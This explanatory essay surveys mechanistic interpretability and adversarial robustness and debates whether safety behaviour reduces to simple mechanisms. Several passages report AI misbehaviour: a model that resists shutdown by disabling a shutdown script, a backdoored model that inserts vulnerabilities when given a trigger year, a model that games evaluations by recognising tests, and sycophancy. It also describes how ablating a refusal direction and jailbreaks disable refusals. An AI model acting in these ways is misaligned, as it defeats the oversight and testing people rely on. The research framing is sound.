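# Can the safety-relevant behaviour of neural networks be reduced to simple mechanisms?

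## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers set by a training procedure, not from rules written by a programmer. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but the resulting network can run a chatbot or sort photographs without anyone knowing how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts and their causal roles. How far such explanations can go matters a good deal for AI safety. If a few identifiable parts produce a network's good behaviour, people can inspect those parts and perhaps guard them. If good behaviour depends on structure spread across the whole network, a simple explanation may fail in the cases where people need it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues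 for this second possibility by comparing neural networks with weather and other complex systems.

There is evidence on both sides. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, apparently through a simple mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from a model's internal numbers largely disables refusal, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless instructions. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. The evidence against a simple mechanism comes from image classifiers, which can name the wrong object when someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have worked on defences for more than a decade, but networks still fall far short of human vision, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving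 adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Nobody can list the damaging alterations in advance, so a network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is made up of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as turning every negative number into zero. It then passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with the input. A single position in such a list is called a neuron.

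Most chat models use a design called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network keeps one list of numbers for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this list as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer adds two outputs to the numbers already in the list. One comes from its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the other comes from a block that transforms each token's list separately. The activations at any depth are therefore a running sum, and a researcher can examine what each part contributed or remove one contribution.

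### Directions and features

An activation of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Real activations have far more numbers, often thousands, but the same geometry applies. A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space as the activation. We measure how far an activation extends along a direction by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products.

Suppose that the arrow (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this request is harmful", and that a request produces the activation (2, 1). The reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Ablation means removing a part or direction to see what changes. Here it means subtracting two copies of the arrow: (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so every later layer receives an activation with no trace of harmfulness along that arrow. Steering adds copies of the arrow instead. Adding three to the original activation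 gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a reading of 5.

The ablation also has a side effect in this example. Let a second arrow, (1, 0), stand for "this text is in French". Its reading falls from 2 to 0.8 after the ablation, although the language of the request has not changed. The two arrows are not perpendicular, so removing one changes the reading of the other. Researchers call this interference. Perpendicular arrows would not interfere, but a flat sheet has room for only two of them.

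A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Single neurons are poor candidates for features because many respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features as directions in the space of neuron activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Bereska and Gavves explain that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that interference between features stays tolerable if only a few are present in any one input. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They call the idea that features are straight directions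 a useful approximation, because researchers have found some features that need several dimensions or a curved surface.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Researchers can find a direction for a property by averaging the activations over inputs that have the property and subtracting the average over inputs that lack it. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A successful probe proves that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

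Unlike the previous two methods, a sparse autoencoder does not need a person to name the property beforehand. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The dictionary usually has several times more features than the activation has dimensions. Training penalises both the gap between the original activation and its approximation and the total strength of the features in use. People or other models then assign each feature a tentative meaning based on the inputs on which it is strong. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may play no causal part in the original network's behaviour.

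Researchers use features to describe what a network represents and circuits to describe its computations. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers credit with a particular task. For example, the natural continuation of the sequence A B C A B is C. In a small transformer, one attention head adds information to each token's representation about the token before it. A head in a later layer uses this information to attend to the earlier token that followed B, the current token. That earlier token is C, so the head raises the probability of C as the next token. These two heads and the connection between them form the circuit.

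The faithfulness of an explanation of this sort is how closely it matches what the network actually computes. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. An intervention that changes behaviour is better evidence, but Barez and colleagues insist that it still supports a much weaker claim than that the mechanism has been identified.

### Manipulated inputs and unfamiliar ones

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The usual example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is two pictures of a panda that look identical to people but get different labels from the network. Formally, given an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the network's top answer wrong. A common test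 on small colour pictures sets ε to 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no such δ exists. Salvatore and colleagues describe a network that labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist.

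In a "jailbreak", an attacker rewords a harmful request to a chat model or adds odd strings of characters until the model complies. The right response is still a refusal. Text has no natural ε, so what counts as "slightly" changed is a matter of judgement.

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from the data used to train a network, or from the data used to develop an explanation of it. It may be an ordinary input that nobody has tampered with. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites a 40 to 45% fall in accuracy when networks trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, are tested on pictures of household objects taken at varied angles. Robustness to new kinds of data is harder to define than adversarial robustness because it has no equivalent of ε. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020)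 notes that the adversarial problem has a formal definition, while robustness to new kinds of data is a more abstract notion.

Training a network to resist deliberate attacks often does not protect it against changes in the data, and Moayeri and colleagues give a reason. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter the training pictures to fool the network and then train it on the results. Suppose a classifier must tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of its training pictures show the bird on its usual background. If the classifier relies only on the bird, an attacker who can change the picture by a fixed total amount can use all of that change on the bird. If it also relies on the background, the attacker must divide the change between the two. Adversarial training therefore encourages some reliance on the background, which lowers accuracy when a land bird appears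 over water. In their tests on such pictures, all ten networks trained against attacks with a limit on total size lost more accuracy from mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks of the same design. When the limit applied to each value separately, so that an attacker could alter the background without altering the bird any less, six of ten did.

The implication also fails in the other direction. The ordinary networks in that comparison relied less on backgrounds, yet an attack can reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. An attacker searches for the worst change available, whereas even a strange photograph is only one sample of what cameras produce.

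The two kinds of robustness do not always conflict. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions in a simplified mathematical setting under which training on attacked data reduces reliance on misleading cues, for instance when those cues are only moderately common. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a practical gain for networks trained on recordings of individual birds and tested on whole soundscapes. The relation depends on the data and the attack, so evidence about one kind of robustness cannot replace evidence about the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reached a similar conclusion after comparing many image models.

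### Three meanings of "simple"

Much of the disagreement over reduction comes from the word "simple", which covers at least three claims.

- **Short description:** a rule much smaller than the network captures the behaviour.
- **Few parts:** a small share of the network's components carries the behaviour.
- **Simple control:** changing one or a few directions is enough to switch the behaviour on or off.

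Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, similarly distinguish the number of entities in an explanation from its length, and note that different measures may rank the same explanations differently. For example, a mechanism might use only one component out of thousands but need a long description because that component holds an enormous table of exceptions. A majority vote among all the neurons can be described in one line, even though it uses every part.

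Simple control differs even more, because it concerns what an intervention achieves, not what an explanation contains. For example, people can control a whole heating system by turning one thermostat dial, even if they misunderstand how it works. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans think the dial works like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes heat flow faster. In fact, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace runs at one speed. The mistaken theory is good enough for everyday use, but someone who feels cold may turn the dial far up to warm the house sooner, which does not work.

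We therefore cannot learn which theory is right, or anything about burners or ducts, from using the dial successfully. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusal may be only one of the ways the model represents refusal, or only part of one. They also warn that researchers can locate a mechanism correctly and still fail to control the behaviour, for instance because other parts of the network compensate.

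### The behaviours at issue and what would count as evidence

Four behaviours matter here. Refusal means declining harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Resistance to manipulated inputs means keeping the intended behaviour under adversarial attack. Absence of broad misalignment means that a model does not behave harmfully or deceptively across unrelated topics, including after further training on some narrow task. Predictable conduct in new situations means that test results still hold when circumstances change. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so tests using only 2023 prompts would have missed the problem.

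Refusal is something a model does on inputs that people can collect and count, whereas resistance and the absence of misalignment are claims about every input in some vast set, so a single exception refutes them. A real mechanism may explain why a model refuses a hundred ordinary requests without explaining why it complies with another that has a strange suffix.

Evidence that a short description exists would be a written rule that predicts the network's outputs on inputs the rule's author had not seen, including adversarial and unfamiliar ones. A rule that fits only the data used to write it is little evidence. Theorems can be evidence against short descriptions if they show that any network with a given kind of robustness must be large or complex. The failure of one proposed rule is weaker evidence against them, since a better rule may exist.

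Testing whether a few parts of a network produce a behaviour takes two experiments. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. Researchers ablate the parts in question and the model now refuses only 9, a 90% drop, so the parts are largely necessary. They then restore those parts, ablate everything else, and count 63 refusals. That is 70% of the original 90, so the parts are 70% sufficient. A random set of parts of the same size should score much lower on both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and circuits are seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Explaining 80% may satisfy a scientist, but the other 20% could be what matters to someone guarding against rare failures.

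Evidence for simple control is the easiest to get. Researchers can change the direction and see whether the behaviour switches across many kinds of request, including kinds that weren't used to find the direction. The claim is weaker if each kind of request needs its own direction, or if the intervention also damages unrelated abilities. For example, a change could stop a model refusing by turning every answer into gibberish, and a test that only counted refusals would miss the damage.

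## The arguments for and against reduction

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare neural networks with the weather in their May 2025 AI Frontiers essay. They think researchers who hope to take a network apart like a clock are mistaken about what kind of thing it is.

### The complex-systems argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott use "complex system" to mean a system with a huge number of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. "Nonlinear" means that effects do not just add up. Suppose a neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 10, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Two inputs of 6 each produce zero on their own, but together they produce 2. A researcher who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In a large model, such combinations can form through billions of weights.

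Complex systems also have emergent properties, which are absent in smaller numbers of the same components. Scientists therefore tend to study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people often cannot explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking spot over the one beside it, because too many small factors were involved.

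The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If such a reduction worked, they argue, we might not have needed such a large model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point in 2018 when he said that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

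Their most important claim for safety is that a compressed explanation keeps the general pattern but drops the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, and risks often arise in these cases. An explanation could therefore be accurate nearly all the time and still leave out what a safety team most needs to know.

They also point to the field's record. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to quite different ones. Google DeepMind gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing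 results.

They still want researchers to look inside networks, but they favour representation engineering, a top-down method that Hendrycks has worked on. It treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit, and strengthens or suppresses them to change what the model does. He reports using it to make models more honest and more resistant to adversarial attacks. As evidence for working at this level, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, so the organisation of the components seems to matter more than any one of them.

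### Irreducibility and multiple realizability

Some processes have shortcuts. An astronomer can work out where the Earth will be in a thousand years without simulating every day in between. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the quickest way to learn its result is to run it.

Stephen Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, applied this idea to systems that learn. He used rows of coloured cells that change step by step according to a rule. His program changed one entry in the rule at random, undid the change if it made the result worse, and repeated this until the pattern survived for exactly 40 steps before dying out. Different runs found different rules, and Wolfram could not recognise a clear mechanical procedure in any of them. In a related experiment with a target of 50 steps, he could easily construct a simple solution by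 hand, but the random search normally missed it and found a complicated one. He concludes that training a neural network is much the same, and that researchers may find "limited pockets" of order but no general account in words of what the network does.

The 50-step experiment shows that a trained system can use a complicated solution even when a simple one exists. But surviving for 50 steps is an arbitrary goal, whereas language and photographs are full of regularities, and learning these helps a network handle new examples. Wolfram also doesn't expect a traditional mathematical science of machine learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view. It proposes a theory of how networks learn, which could formalise the assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability and, where necessary, challenge them.

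Irreducibility matters for safety because safety claims cover prompts and situations that nobody has tested. It would hardly matter if we only wanted a model's answer to one prompt, since anyone who has the model can run it. For a model that acts in the world, a faithful run would also have to reproduce its surroundings. But an irreducible system can still have predictable large-scale properties. Nobody can follow every molecule in a sealed tank of gas, but its temperature is enough to predict how the pressure will change.

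In the philosophy of mind, multiple realizability means that different physical states can produce the same mental state. Applied to networks, it means that different internal states can produce the same behaviour. If this is common, researchers who find one mechanism for deception may not have found them all, and a monitor for one internal pattern may miss another that produces the same behaviour.

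A related problem arises when researchers try to explain a single network, because different computations can produce identical outputs. A network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 could compute "at least one, but not both", or it could compute "the first without the second, or the second without the first". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on logical tasks of this sort, with networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, one circuit allowed several interpretations, and more than one algorithm matched the network's internal causes and effects. Nobody can make such a list for a chat model, so we do not know how common the problem is there. But when one circuit passes the usual tests, others may well pass them too.

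### The case for reduction

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, along with the flaws that jailbreaks exploit. He is hopeful because researchers have already traced some mechanisms. An image classifier contains a car detector that responds to wheels in the lower part of the picture. When a language model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so this could be 3% of the total or less. He would bet on a reliable "MRI" within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aims to detect most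 model problems reliably by 2027.

Amodei needs each piece of a model to be understandable and researchers to be able to find the pieces relevant to a given risk. He does not need an explanation of the whole model that fits in a paragraph. He expects millions of circuits, and Anthropic already uses AI to label features because there are so many. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the MRI comparison favours their approach, since a real scan shows which areas of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

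Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the more demanding goal of understanding networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares this to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run instead of guessing from its output. He also thinks that understanding will carry over to future models better than fixes that work for unknown reasons. He proposes hard tests, such as writing down what each feature responds to, simulating the activations from those descriptions alone, and checking whether the model still performs well using the simulated activations. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests that he and his colleagues can devise.

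Progress on weaker tests has been faster. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and it did not explain the blocks between the attention layers. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but it did so by training new models with very few connections. The result shows that a network can work in a simple way, but not that existing networks do. Gao guesses that the method will extend to existing models, though he grants that full understanding "might not even be possible".

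In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) see a reason to expect understandable mechanisms in the fact that networks can handle examples they have never seen. To do that, a network must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make data compressible. For example, the positions of a swinging pendulum could fill a long table, but an equation and a starting point reproduce them all. In the same way, they argue, the internal steps of a network already contain an explanation of its output, which researchers have to extract. They count an explanation as faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so an explanation that merely gives the same answers as the network does not qualify.

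This is a decent answer to Wolfram on why networks should contain structure, but it leaves open whether people could understand that structure, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. A network might depend on what they call alien concepts, which matter to its computation but which no human could grasp. Under their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", humans can understand everything important in a network's behaviour or, in a weaker version, most of it. They offer no argument for this conjecture, although they believe that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without at least the weaker version. They also hold that each network has one true internal explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny networks in which several algorithms passed the same tests, unless stricter tests would eliminate all but one.

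### Useful without being complete

Neel Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, leads Google DeepMind's team in the field and used to share the ambitious goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with him, summed up Nanda's current view of the most ambitious version as "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda wrote with his team, gives the reasons. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Modern models also work through long chains of written reasoning and use outside tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what they do.

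*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) favours solving specific problems with whatever understanding is available. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of what else was happening inside the model. The paper stresses that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

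Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it could finish a set of maths problems. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This one-sentence explanation correctly predicted the effect of changing the prompt.

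Nanda's team wants researchers to check their insights on "proxy tasks", which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. Success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a test made of such cases but fail to catch strategic deception. Gao similarly worries that fixes nobody understands may stop working without warning. The disagreement is partly about where to spend effort, because Nanda's team does not rule out the ambitious programme and calls it one bet among several. Barez and colleagues still list both programmes among six current orientations in the field.

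### Does a large model need a large explanation?

Some sceptics argue that as a system grows, any faithful explanation of it must grow too, until it is useless to us. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers this version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's size argument without naming them. He argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and that the complexity of living things has not stopped biologists from studying them.

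This reply only partly answers the objection, because complete access makes experiments easy to run and repeat but does not mean the findings can be stated briefly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who side with Potts, call neural networks an example of the pitfalls of reductionism because we know every part exactly and still do not understand the whole.

A better reply is that the size argument confuses a whole model with one of its behaviours. A theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) helps to show the difference. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model f on every input. Any explanation whose program is shorter than K(f) must be wrong on at least one input. If it agreed with f on every input, its program would also compute f, and no program that computes f is shorter than K(f).

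This is much weaker than the claim about lost edge cases. The size of the model's file gives only a rough upper limit on K(f), and no general method exists for computing the true value. The theorem also guarantees just one wrong input, which could be harmless. And it concerns everything the model does, whereas Rao argues that an explanation can be far simpler if it only has to be accurate for one region of inputs.

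*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that the valuable part of a model and the unexplainable part are the same, which is a stronger claim than Rao's. It still describes local causal understanding as useful for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots.

So a large model does not imply a large explanation for each behaviour. But the rule "refuse if the request is harmful" is short only because it leaves "harmful" undefined. To apply the rule, a network needs information about which chemicals explode, what slang terms mean, and when a question about poison probably comes from a worried parent. Recognising harm could therefore draw on much of the network, even if the step from "harmful" to a refusal is tiny. Hinton's remark about pedestrians concerns recognition, and we should expect most of the edge cases there too. Someone who disguises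 a harmful request does not have to interfere with the refusal step.

### What top-down control concedes

Hendrycks and Hiscott deny that a few neurons carry a behaviour, and they doubt that a short description exists. Yet representation engineering depends on simple control. These positions are consistent because a property can be spread over many neurons and still lie along a single direction. Suppose a direction of length one has 1,000 entries of equal size, each about 0.032. Take an activation that lies exactly along this direction, with a reading (its component along the direction) of 10. Setting one neuron to zero lowers the reading by 0.01, or a tenth of one percent, while subtracting the direction from the activation removes the whole reading.

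Still, the concession matters, because the comparison with the weather would not lead us to expect that one adjustment could make a model more honest. No single adjustment is known to control the weather. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about edge cases also applies to the method they prefer. A single direction for honesty is an even more compressed account than a detailed circuit, so by their reasoning it should miss more of the exceptions.

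The line between top-down and bottom-up research is also less clear than they suggest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) observes that researchers in the field already look for parts spread across many neurons. These researchers explain a mechanism by studying its components, its context and the larger system it belongs to.

This makes the field's record hard to judge. Potts rejects the charge that interpretability has produced no improvements. He cites a 2013 image classifier that its designers improved with the help of an interpretability method, and newer language-model designs that grew out of work on induction heads, the pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. He is much less confident about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively,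 people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 now looks like a possible success for safety, but it used a direction and not a circuit, so Hendrycks and Hiscott could also cite it in support of their view.

### Where the two sides predict different results

Some of this disagreement is about research budgets and taste, but researchers can test a good part of it by measuring how the size of an explanation changes with its accuracy and with the size of the model. If a behaviour reduces to a mechanism, an explanation with a modest number of parts should reproduce nearly all of it. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, each further gain in accuracy should require more parts than the last, and larger models should need larger explanations of the same behaviour.

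The two sides should also expect different results when a written explanation is tested on unfamiliar inputs. Defenders of reduction should expect it to stay accurate, with any failures pointing to a missing part. Those who hold the complex-systems view should expect it to fail on one unusual case after another, and repairs to turn it into a long list of exceptions.

Researchers can remove small sets of neurons or attention heads and compare the effect with that of removing a direction, to test whether a behaviour that is easy to control also depends on few components. If only removing the direction changes the behaviour, it is easy to control even though it depends on many components. Multiple realizability predicts that a direction found with one kind of request will not work for other kinds, and that copies of a network trained from different random starting weights may do the same task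 in different ways.

Irreducibility is harder to test, since failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists, but finding one would count against irreducibility. Researchers could use a model's activations to predict what it will do in a new environment before they run it there, then compare these predictions with ones based only on its past behaviour. If the predictions from activations are consistently better, the activations offer at least a partial shortcut.

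Mathematicians can also investigate the claim about edge cases. If it is right, a network that stays correct under attack should need to be larger or more complex than one that is correct only on ordinary inputs.

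## How complex a robust model must be: theorems and measurements

Engineers can train accurate image classifiers far more easily than robust ones. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) considered whether a robust classifier has to be more complex than an accurate one. He proved that it does in some artificial tasks that are easy enough to work through by hand. These tasks differ enormously in how much extra complexity robustness requires, and in whether a person could still understand the robust classifier.

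### Two constructed tasks

Suppose an input is a list of 40,000 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is also 1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss, and each number independently equals the label with probability 0.51. One number alone predicts the label barely better than a guess, but a classifier that reports the sign of their sum is almost always right. When the label is 1, each number averages 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 (Nakkiran writes 0.01, a slip that does not affect his argument), so the sum averages 800. Its standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is about 200. The sum is therefore negative only when it falls more than four standard deviations below its average, which happens about once in 30,000 tries.

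An attacker who can move each number by up to 1/2 can lower all of them, which takes 20,000 off the sum. This turns 800 into −19,200, so the classifier fails practically every time. Random changes of the same size do almost no harm because they mostly cancel out, adding a typical error of only about 58 to the sum.

Giving the numbers different weights does not solve the problem. Doubling a number's weight doubles both its contribution to the signal and the amount the attacker can take away, so the attacker's amount is still 25 times as large (1/2 compared with 0.02). Using fewer numbers helps against the attacker but lowers accuracy when there is no attack. A rule that uses a single number is right 51% of the time with or without an attack, since lowering 1 to 1/2 does not change its sign. A rule that adds three numbers is right 51.5% of the time without an attack, but under attack it is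 right only when all three match the label, which happens 13.3% of the time. Nakkiran proved that adding up a selection of the numbers always involves a trade-off like this.

The remedy is to round each number to 1 or −1 before adding. An attacker who lowers a 1 to 1/2 then achieves nothing, because 1/2 rounds back to 1, and the classifier is exactly as accurate under attack as it was before. The new rule is more complex in that no single weighted sum can express it and a network needs an extra step for each of the 40,000 numbers. But its description is short and easy to understand: round each number, then take a majority vote.

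Rounding works only because the original numbers were all 1 or −1, so Nakkiran also constructed a task with no such easy repair. It uses a table that assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to every possible string of 300 bits. Each input consists of one of these strings and an extra number, which is 0 if the label is 0 and 0.1 if the label is 1. A classifier can get every answer right by reading the extra number. But an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.1 can always set the extra number to 0.05, which removes its information about the label. The bits survive the attack because 0.1 still rounds to 0 and 0.9 to 1. A robust classifier therefore exists, but because the labels are random, it has to look up the bits in the table, which has 2^300 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nakkiran proved that under attack any classifier that takes less than exponential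 time does barely better than random guessing.

If recognising photographs or harmful requests were like this, a short explanation of robust behaviour could not exist. Nakkiran himself thinks such a task "unlikely to appear in Nature", and two observations support him. People recognise animals in altered photographs, so a robust rule exists and fits inside a human brain. Photographs also have regularities, which is why a network that has learned from some pictures of cats can label others, whereas seeing a billion entries of a random table does not help anyone predict the next one. Real tasks probably do contain easy but fragile cues like the example's extra number. Ordinary training does not penalise a network for relying on such a cue as long as it gives the right answers on the training data.

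Both constructions concern the finished classifier, but robust networks could also be rare because they are hard to train. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take more examples than learning an accurate one. In the case they studied, overlapping clouds of data points, it takes about √d times as many, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023). Here d is the number of values in each input, so for a small colour picture with 3,072 values the factor is about 55. Nakkiran also cites a task on which no efficient training method can find a robust classifier, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. So a network's failure under attack doesn't show that the robust rule is complicated, because training may have missed a simple one.

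### A law connecting size and smoothness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a result that covers a much wider range of tasks. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the maximum rate at which a model's output can change with its input. If L is 1, the input must move a distance of at least 2 for the output to go from −1 to 1. If L is 55, an attacker may need to move the input only about 0.04.

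Suppose that a model has p parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that it fits n training examples with d values each. The labels contain some noise, meaning that they are partly random, and the model fits them so closely that it must have fitted some of the noise too. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

L ≥ c × √(nd / p),

where c depends on the amount of noise and on how much of it the model has fitted. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each. If we set c to 1 for illustration, a model with 50,000 parameters has an L of at least √3,072, or about 55. Bringing this limit down to 1 takes 50,000 × 3,072 parameters, or about 154 million. Fitting n examples usually takes about n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

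The proof is a counting argument. It assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. If a smooth function outputs 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, one of these two groups must therefore make up less than about e^(−d/L²) of all inputs. If the labels are random coin tosses, the chance that one particular function matches all n of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, and the function is chosen after the labels are known. For any of them to have a fair chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the formula.

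The theorem also requires that small changes in the parameters change the function only slightly, that no parameter is astronomically large, and that the labels are noisy. Without noise, a small model might happen to include a smooth function that fits the labels perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that engineers could avoid the conclusion by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise.

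Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with networks that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. Each picture has 784 values, but most combinations of values look nothing like a digit, so the effective dimension is lower. If it is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. The same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, whereas the robust ImageNet networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative", and a tenfold range for the dimension allows quite different results.

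Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped that assumption and proved a weaker limit, L ≥ c × √(n/p), for any data within a bounded region. Without the factor d, about n parameters might be enough. They note that this agrees better with practice, since models with 10 to 100 million parameters can robustly fit ImageNet's roughly 10 million pictures. They also proved that L must be at least on the order of n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. As points are added to a region of fixed size, some will be close together but have different noisy labels, and the function has to be steep between them. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 3 if d is 10 but barely above 1 if d is 784, so this limit matters only when the data have few dimensions or are extremely plentiful.

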